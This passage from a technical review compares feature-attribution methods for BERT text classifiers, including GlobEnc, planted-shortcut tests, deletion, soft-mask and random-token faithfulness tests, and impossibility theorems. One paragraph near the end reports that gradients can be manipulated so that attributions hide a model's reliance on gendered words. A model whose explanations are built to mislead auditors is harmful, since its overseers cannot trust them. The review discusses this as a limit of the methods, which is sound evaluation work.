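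Reference texts from another class worked best and those from the same class worked worst, which supports the idea that the subtraction removes what the classes share. But the method compares hidden states by position. If "not" is the fifth token, it is compared with the fifth token of an unrelated review, which may be a comma or part of a name. With a single reference, the difference between the two hidden states has no obvious meaning, though averaging over many references presumably reduces this problem. Choosing the scores by a deletion test also gives the method an advantage in any later evaluation that deletes tokens.

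### Following the mixture forward

GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, works forward from the tokens and measures how much each one contributes to the final [CLS] state, without using a logit. In each layer, it splits the output at position $i$ into parts from each position $j$, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, but carries the split through the layer's second LayerNorm. The lengths of these parts form a matrix $N^l$ with a row for each output and a column for each input. Rollout multiplies these matrices as $N^{12} N^{11} \cdots N^1$ to give the contributions over the whole model, and the [CLS] row of the product contains the token scores.

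Like Ali and colleagues' fix, this method holds attention weights and LayerNorm denominators constant. It also leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward block, because GELU prevents an exact split of the block's output among input tokens. Rollout multiplies vector lengths and ignores direction, so if "not" reaches [CLS] by two routes whose contributions cancel, rollout adds them instead. The calculation doesn't use any logits, so the scores are the same for "negative" and "positive" and can't show which class a word supports.

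Modarressi and colleagues judged GlobEnc by its rank correlation with gradient times input on fine-tuned BERT-base, using the L2 norm:

| Rollout of | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Lengths of the parts, without residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| With residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| With residual connection and first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
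| With residual connection and both LayerNorms | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The residual connection makes a large difference, as expected if information about a token mostly stays at that token's position. The collapse in the fourth row is more surprising. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two LayerNorms in a layer have a few extreme scale weights that counteract each other, and they suspect that including only one LayerNorm distorts the lengths. High values in the last row mean that two quite different calculations agree about which tokens matter. They aren't independent proof that either calculation is faithful, because gradient times input is one of the methods being examined.

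The method that Mersha and Kalita propose combines a backward and a forward pass through the layers. For each layer $b$, it takes the Layer Integrated Gradients score at each position, with a zero reference, and rescales these scores to a fixed range. Call the result $\tilde R$. It then multiplies these scores by the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weights $A^{(b)}$, averages over heads, and adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection:

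$$\bar A^{(b)} = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}} \Big[ \lambda\, \nabla A^{(b)} \odot \tilde R + (1 - \lambda)\, \tilde R \Big] + I .$$

Finally, it normalises the rows and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. Mersha and Kalita set $\lambda$ to 1 in all their experiments, which removes the second term.

Unlike GlobEnc, this method gives signed scores for a chosen class, but the scores are no longer in units of the logit. Layer Integrated Gradients scores add up to a change in the logit. The method then rescales them, multiplies them by another gradient and normalises the rows, so conservation is only approximate, as Mersha and Kalita acknowledge. It also assumes that the residual connection has a weight of 1 before normalisation, whereas GlobEnc measures the weight. The order of the product matters when reimplementing the method. The paper's formula puts layer 1 on the left, but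 if rows stand for outputs, as they do in GlobEnc, each later layer has to multiply from the left.

Mersha and Kalita follow the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing" through a BERT-base classifier. The scores are low and evenly spread in the first four layers, rise to a local peak at layer 8, and are highest at layer 12, where they concentrate on "absolutely" and "amazing". If the classifier reads only the [CLS] vector, Integrated Gradients, like the plain product, gives those two words a score of zero on the output of layer 12. Their scores at layer 12 must therefore come from the vectors that enter that layer, or from the combination with attention. On text, Mersha and Kalita tested their method by its overlap with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons, which measures plausibility. They ran insertion and deletion tests only on images.

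## Tests of faithfulness on BERT classifiers

A test of faithfulness needs a standard other than agreement with annotators, which can't show which words a classifier used. Bastings and colleagues created one in 2021 by inserting words that determine the label into the training data. Once a classifier has learned to rely on an inserted word, the tester knows roughly what the right explanation is, and a faithful method should rank that word first.

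### Planting words of known importance

They used three English datasets, each with two classes. SST2 contains film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB contains full reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. Into copies of each dataset they planted shortcuts made of new tokens that the original texts never use:

- With a single-token shortcut, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
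- With a token in context, #0 and #1 settle the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the one that comes first gives the label.

To make each example, they inserted the tokens at random positions in a randomly chosen text and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted a single special token into some ordinary texts and left the label unchanged, so that a special token wouldn't by itself mark a text as artificial.

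They then checked that the models used the shortcut. On a test set in which every text contained one, the BERT models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent on the same texts, which is chance, so the other words in those texts were not enough for them to predict the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on unmodified test reviews by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the shortcut types.

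The main measure is precision. For a two-token shortcut, precision is the fraction of a method's two highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts. The comparison included LIME, which repeatedly hides random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. It also included an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT: Input X Gradient | BERT: gradient, L2 norm | BERT: Integrated Gradients, [MASK] reference | BERT: LIME | LSTM: Input X Gradient | LSTM: gradient, L2 norm |
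|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| SST2, context | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| SST2, order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| IMDB, single | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, context | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| IMDB, order | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Toxicity, single | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
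| Toxicity, context | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Toxicity, order | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

On BERT, Input X Gradient does badly even with a single planted word, while the plain gradient's L2 norm is almost perfect. On the LSTM, Input X Gradient does better than the L2 norm in seven of the nine cases, so a method's success on one architecture is poor evidence that it will work on another. Success with single words is also poor evidence of success with pairs. On the LSTM, Input X Gradient's score falls from 1.00 to 0.35 on the same IMDB reviews when the shortcut depends on context.

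These results come from one training run per model, on English texts with two classes. Bastings and colleagues report only the signed sum for the product. The planted words could also favour the gradient, because their embeddings come from fine-tuning alone and may differ in length from those of ordinary words. LayerNorm discards the length of the embedding sum, so a shorter sum has a proportionally larger gradient, and the planted words could have large gradients partly for that reason. Comparing the lengths would check this.

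*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) gives later evidence that the gradient's norm can identify a shortcut that nobody planted. The study took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and sorted them into five groups by the words with the highest gradient norms. In one group, whose top terms were 10, 4, 3, / and 2, 98 per cent of the reviews stated a rating such as "3 out of 10", which gives the label away. This group contained half of the 245 reviews with such a rating. Integrated Gradients did poorly at the same task, and the study didn't test Input X Gradient.

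### Large scores with the wrong sign

Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted words. For a single planted word in SST2, Input X Gradient has a mean rank of 17, which is close to the bottom of such short texts and worse than a random order would give. Yet the method ranks the word first in 29 per cent of texts. If it ranked the word last in all the others, the mean would be 17 for texts of about 24 tokens.

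So Input X Gradient may be giving the planted word a large score with the wrong sign. This fits an example in the same paper, a review sentence where the token "eastwood" has the highest score by the gradient's L2 norm and the lowest by Input X Gradient. A simple mistake in handling signs is unlikely, because Input X Gradient finds single words perfectly on the LSTM. LayerNorm is one possible cause, since it ties a word's signed score to the opposite of the score for its position and segment. If the sign is the problem, the absolute value of the signed sum, which Denil and colleagues used in 2014, would find the planted words much more often. Bastings and colleagues don't report that variant.

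The gradient's mean over the 768 dimensions also does badly on BERT, with precision between 0.34 and 0.46, and here there is a definite mathematical reason. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, so adding the same constant $c$ to every entry of the embedding sum at position $i$ changes nothing. Writing $F$ for the logit as a function of that embedding sum and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones,

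$$\sum_d g_{i,d} = \frac{d}{dc}\, F(e_i + c\,\mathbf{1})\Big|_{c=0} = 0 .$$

The gradient's mean is therefore zero at every token, so ranking tokens by it only ranks rounding errors. These errors tend to be largest at the planted word, where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary, so the word should rank at the top about half the time and at the bottom otherwise.

The reported numbers appear to fit this pattern. On IMDB, the average rank is 132 for a single planted word. With two planted words, at least one should land at the bottom three times out of four, so the expected rank is 1.5 times as large, or about 198. The reported value is 203. There is another sign of rounding error. When a model has a single logit, explaining the probability instead of the logit shouldn't change how the words in a text are ranked. Among the methods that use a single gradient, it changes the results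 only for this mean on BERT.

Bastings and colleagues describe a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, also from 2021, that used the gradient's mean to look for single-word shortcuts in SST2 and found them only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. It would be a mistake to attribute this low rate to gradients in general, because it resulted from reducing the gradient to its mean.

### Tests in which the product does well

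The strongest result for Input X Gradient comes from Zaman and Belinkov (2022). They fine-tuned the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R on English sentence pairs, then gave them the same pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A translation should lead the model to the same answer for the same reasons, so a faithful method should give corresponding words similar scores. They matched the words automatically and computed the rank correlation between the English scores and those for each translation.

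Input X Gradient had the highest correlation of any method, 0.72, with the L2 norm, but only 0.06 with the mean. Both figures come from the same products on the same models, and only the last step of the calculation differs. Unstable signs would also explain this gap, because they affect the mean but not the norm.

The correlation may not measure faithfulness. The L2 norm of a layer's activations scored 0.70, although activations without a gradient are the same for every class. A faithful method should probably be consistent between translations, but an unfaithful one can be too. The correlation also depends on how well the model handles the language. Averaged over all methods, it was 0.41 for Spanish and 0.14 for Thai.

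Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment datasets and deleted words from the texts it classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy fell at about the same rate whether the scores came from Input X Gradient, the plain gradient or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. A method that traces attention weights did hardly better than random deletion.

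They also fine-tuned each model again from a different random start and correlated the scores from the two runs. For Input X Gradient, the correlations ranged from 0.82 on IMDB to 0.91 on SST-5, a five-class version of the film-review sentences, so the scores don't depend heavily on the randomness of one training run. But the attention method had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 despite being almost useless in the deletion test, which shows that a method can be stable because it repeats the same mistakes.

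Wu and Ong's scores are L2 norms, so their results don't contradict those of Bastings and colleagues. The table lists the tests that compare the product with the gradient's size.

| Test | Reduction of the product | Input X Gradient | Gradient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted words, precision (Bastings and colleagues) | Signed sum | 0.29–0.59 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Consistency between languages (Zaman and Belinkov) | Mean | 0.06 | 0.57 |
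| Consistency between languages (Zaman and Belinkov) | L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Fall in probability after deletion (Zaman and Belinkov) | Mean | 0.295 | 0.316 |
| Fall in probability after deletion (Zaman and Belinkov) | L2 norm | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| Correlation between training runs (Wu and Ong) | L2 norm | 0.82–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 |

In the last column, the gradient's size is always its L2 norm. The product does poorly in the tests that keep its sign, but about as well as the gradient, or better, in those that drop it. The table has no test of the product's L2 norm on planted words, so the results of Bastings and colleagues count against the signed sum on BERT but leave the norm untested.

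The signed sum still has some value on Transformers. In Ali and colleagues' 2022 insertion test, it ordered tokens far better than chance, though their classifiers took only their embeddings from BERT. An insertion test is also easier than a planted-word test. A long review has many words that support its label, and a method can do well by ranking enough of them near the top. With a planted word, the method has to find one particular token, and a wrong sign sends that token to the bottom of the ranking.

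An earlier study by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), compared many of the same methods. Zaman and Belinkov cite it for the finding that gradient methods are usually more faithful than perturbation methods, and their own results agree. Zhao and Aletras, in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), cite it for the finding that no method is always the most faithful. The later results are consistent with this, since they vary with the architecture, the reduction and the test.

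### What a deletion test measures

Deletion tests are the most common kind because they need neither planted words nor translations. Two measures, both from DeYoung and colleagues' 2020 benchmark ERASER, have become standard. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for text $x$, and let $R$ be the highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R) .$$

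Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the top tokens, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those tokens, and it should be small. Researchers usually average each measure over several cutoffs, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

Suppose a classifier gives "The film did not empower us." a 0.95 probability of being negative, and a method ranks the tokens "not" and "em" highest. Deleting them leaves "The film did ##power us." and lowers the probability to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only these two tokens gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.15.

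Neither text resembles anything in the training data. In ordinary text, ##power always continues an earlier piece, but here it follows "did". The probability may have fallen because the evidence is gone or because the model responds erratically to a broken sentence, and the measure can't distinguish these causes. Deleting only "not" avoids the broken word, but "The film did empower us." is grammatical and has the opposite meaning, so the fall in probability reflects new evidence for "positive" as well as lost evidence for "negative".

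Zaman and Belinkov ran both measures on their models, and the methods scored nearly the same. Comprehensiveness was between 0.28 and 0.32 for every method and reduction. They conclude that noise from unnatural inputs hides the differences between methods. That is plausible, but the methods may also select equally useful tokens. Without a random selection for comparison, it is hard to know whether a fall of 0.3 is more than deleting random tokens would cause.

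### Softer masks

Zhao and Aletras replace deletion with partial masking. Suppose a token has a score $a$ between 0 and 1. To measure sufficiency, they keep each entry of its embedding with probability $a$ and set the others to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, they keep each entry with probability $1 - a$. A token with a score of 0.7 keeps about 538 of its 768 entries in the first case and 230 in the second. This method uses every token's score instead of only the top tokens, and it doesn't remove any token completely unless its score is close to 0 or 1. Signed scores must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the choice of rescaling can affect the result.

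To judge the measures themselves, they checked how often each one preferred a real attribution to random scores for the same text. Ordinary comprehensiveness did so in 39 per cent of cases and ordinary sufficiency in 35 per cent. With soft masks the figures rose to 53 and 46 per cent. Two of their four datasets use BERT, and on these the results for Input X Gradient are uneven:

| Measure | SST, deletion | SST, soft mask | AG News, deletion | AG News, soft mask |
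|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.314 | 0.658 |
| Sufficiency | 0.324 | 0.495 | 0.320 | 0.294 |

Values below one half are strange because they mean that the product's scores rated no higher than random ones in most cases. Zhao and Aletras take this as a weakness of the measure because they assume that real attributions are more faithful than random scores, which is what one would want the measure to test. If the product's signs are often wrong on BERT, a good measure might also rate random scores higher.

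Partially masked embeddings aren't natural inputs either. Dropout trains BERT on embeddings with a few missing entries, but not on embeddings with most of their entries missing.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a further bias. With soft masks, a method whose scores are higher on average keeps more of the text and can do better at sufficiency for that reason alone. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but on average the first keeps 60 per cent of them and the second 42 per cent.

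Their correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1n \sum_i a_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

For a target of 0.42, the first method needs $\alpha = 2$ and the second needs $\alpha = 1$. The two sets of scores are then identical, and so are the results. Huang and Chan repeat the test over a range of targets and compare the curves. They run it both with attention weights recomputed for the masked text and with the weights held at their original values. Holding the weights fixed leaves out any effect a token has by changing them, much as constant-attention attribution does.

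They include Input X Gradient among their methods but test only Llama and Mistral, which generate text. No single method was best for sufficiency across their experiments. The correction would work equally well on a BERT classifier, and applying it there would show whether the earlier soft-mask results still hold.

### Retraining after deletion

One can also retrain the model on inputs with text deleted, so that the unfamiliarity of such inputs no longer explains a loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images in 2019. They remove the features that a method ranks highest from all the training data, train a new model, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. If the features mattered, the difference should be large.

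But the new model isn't the one whose prediction needed explaining. If "dreadful" and "unwatchable" always appear together in reviews and a classifier uses only "dreadful", a faithful method ranks "dreadful" first. After that word is removed, the new model learns to use "unwatchable" and loses no accuracy, so the faithful method appears to have failed. Madsen and colleagues adapted the test to text in 2021 by removing a few tokens at a time, retraining, and computing new scores with each new model. In this example, the second round would find and remove "unwatchable", and accuracy would then fall. According to Bastings and colleagues, the 2021 study used LSTMs and found that the best method depends on the task.

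F-Fidelity, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the existing model on perturbed inputs, which takes less compute than full retraining. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that this shows whether an attribution would be faithful for a model that can handle such inputs, while a user wants to know about the model in use. The objection applies more strongly to full retraining.

### Comparison with random tokens

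Basu and Chakraborty leave the model alone and ask whether a method's top tokens do better than random sets of the same size. They keep the top fifth of the tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(R) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $s(x)$ is the score of the full text, $s(R)$ the score with only the chosen tokens left, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score of an empty text. In their illustration, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone have 0.72, and the empty text has 0.50. Retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If that beats 46 of 50 random pairs of words, the win rate is 92 per cent. A method no better than chance would win about half the time.

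The tests remove words in two ways. One deletes them, and the other replaces them with words from other texts, excluding words that give away a label. The result often depends on the method. For one Llama model judging pairs of sentences, the win rate of attention scores was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. Of 28 combinations of model and dataset, 5 switched between positive evidence and none when the removal method changed. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50 per cent, meaning their top tokens did worse than random ones.

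These figures come from language models that generate text, but the appendix has results for BERT-base on five datasets, with 100 random sets per text. On IMDB, a method labelled "gradient" beat the random sets significantly in 57.4 per cent of texts, a higher share than attention, LIME or Integrated Gradients. It never beat them significantly on SST-2, BoolQ, MultiRC or e-SNLI. The label doesn't show whether the method multiplies by the input, so we can't draw conclusions about Input X Gradient from these results.

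The zeros may also overstate the failure. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If Basu and Chakraborty corrected for multiple testing across all 500 texts of a dataset at once, no text would pass unless at least 50 had p-values at or near this minimum. The reported rate could then only be zero or at least 10 per cent, and a method might beat every random set in 49 texts and still score zero.

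The idea is easy to apply to a single text. Continuing from the earlier code, with `phi` as the products at the word embeddings, this measures the fall in probability after masking the two highest-scoring tokens and compares it with masking random pairs:

```python
def prob(x):
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(input_ids=x, attention_mask=mask).logits
    return out.softmax(-1)[0, k].item()

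def fall(positions):
    changed = ids.clone()
    changed[0, positions] = tokenizer.mask_token_id
    return prob(ids) - prob(changed)

s = phi.sum(-1)[0]                                  # signed sums
inner = torch.arange(1, ids.shape[1] - 1)           # no [CLS], no separator
top = inner[s[inner].topk(2).indices]
rand = [inner[torch.randperm(len(inner))[:2]] for _ in range(100)]
wins = sum(fall(top) > fall(r) for r in rand) / 100
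```

The example sentence has only 28 such pairs, so one could try them all. Replacing the signed sum with `phi.norm(dim=-1)[0]` repeats the comparison for the L2 norm. It would also make sense to replace the mask token with words from other reviews, since a result that holds under only one kind of removal is weak evidence.

### Gradients that say little about predictions

None of these tests uses a model designed to produce misleading attributions. A gradient depends on how a function behaves very close to the input, and one can change that behaviour without visibly changing the function. For example, $f(x) = 3x$ has an Input X Gradient score of 3 at $x = 1$. Adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative by as much as 10, so the score can be anywhere between −7 and 13.

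In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues altered the gradients of a BERT classifier while leaving its predictions nearly intact. Input X Gradient and Layer Gradient X Activation both multiply by a gradient, so both are vulnerable to this manipulation. A developer who wanted to hide a model's reliance on gendered words could in principle alter its gradients so that these methods attribute its predictions to other words.

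This evidence matters most when an auditor can't trust the people who supplied the model. It is weaker for ordinary models, because normal training doesn't push a network toward misleading gradients. But normal training also does little to prevent them, since the usual objective rewards correct outputs and doesn't directly constrain the gradient with respect to the input.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, any attribution method that is linear and satisfies conservation can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. Integrated Gradients has both properties.

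Input X Gradient is linear, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. But the theorem doesn't apply to it on BERT, because it doesn't satisfy conservation there. The same is true of Layer Gradient X Activation at most layers. A much simpler argument does apply to both methods. At $x = 2$, the saturating function $M(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has the same value and derivative as a function that is 1 everywhere, but setting $x$ to zero changes only the value of $M$. A method that uses only the input and the gradient at that input gives both functions the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

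The argument shows that the scores can't be guaranteed to be faithful for every function. Measuring how often they fail on real classifiers requires experiments like those above.

### Missing tests of hidden layers and recent models

None of these evaluations tests Layer Gradient X Activation on the hidden states of a BERT classifier. Zaman and Belinkov include a layer's activations but don't multiply them by the gradient. The nearest recent comparison is *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which applies Grad-CAM to the final hidden layer of BERT-base. Of thirteen established methods, Grad-CAM agreed best with human annotators on two of three datasets.

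That result concerns plausibility, and it may show how far plausibility can be from faithfulness. Mihaila's classifier uses only the final [CLS] state. If Grad-CAM used the output of layer 12, it scored words by vectors that had no effect on the prediction, yet matched the annotators better than most methods did.

Planting a shortcut word in the text would be a good starting point for testing Layer Gradient X Activation, but precision alone wouldn't be enough. By layer 8, attention may have copied the shortcut to [CLS] or to a neighbouring word. A faithful score for that layer should then be high at the new position, but precision would count this as a mistake. A fairer test would set each hidden state to zero, or replace it with the one from the same text without the shortcut, and compare the change in the logit with the gradient's estimate. Testing one SST2 sentence at all twelve layers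 would take about 300 forward passes, which is little compute for a model of BERT's size.

The tests that clearly include Input X Gradient on fine-tuned BERT classifiers date from 2021 to 2023. Of the 2026 papers, Huang and Chan test Input X Gradient but no encoder, Mihaila uses BERT but leaves out Input X Gradient, and Basu and Chakraborty do not specify their gradient method. Running the comparison with random tokens on BERT, with both the signed sum and the L2 norm, would be more informative than any of these three papers.
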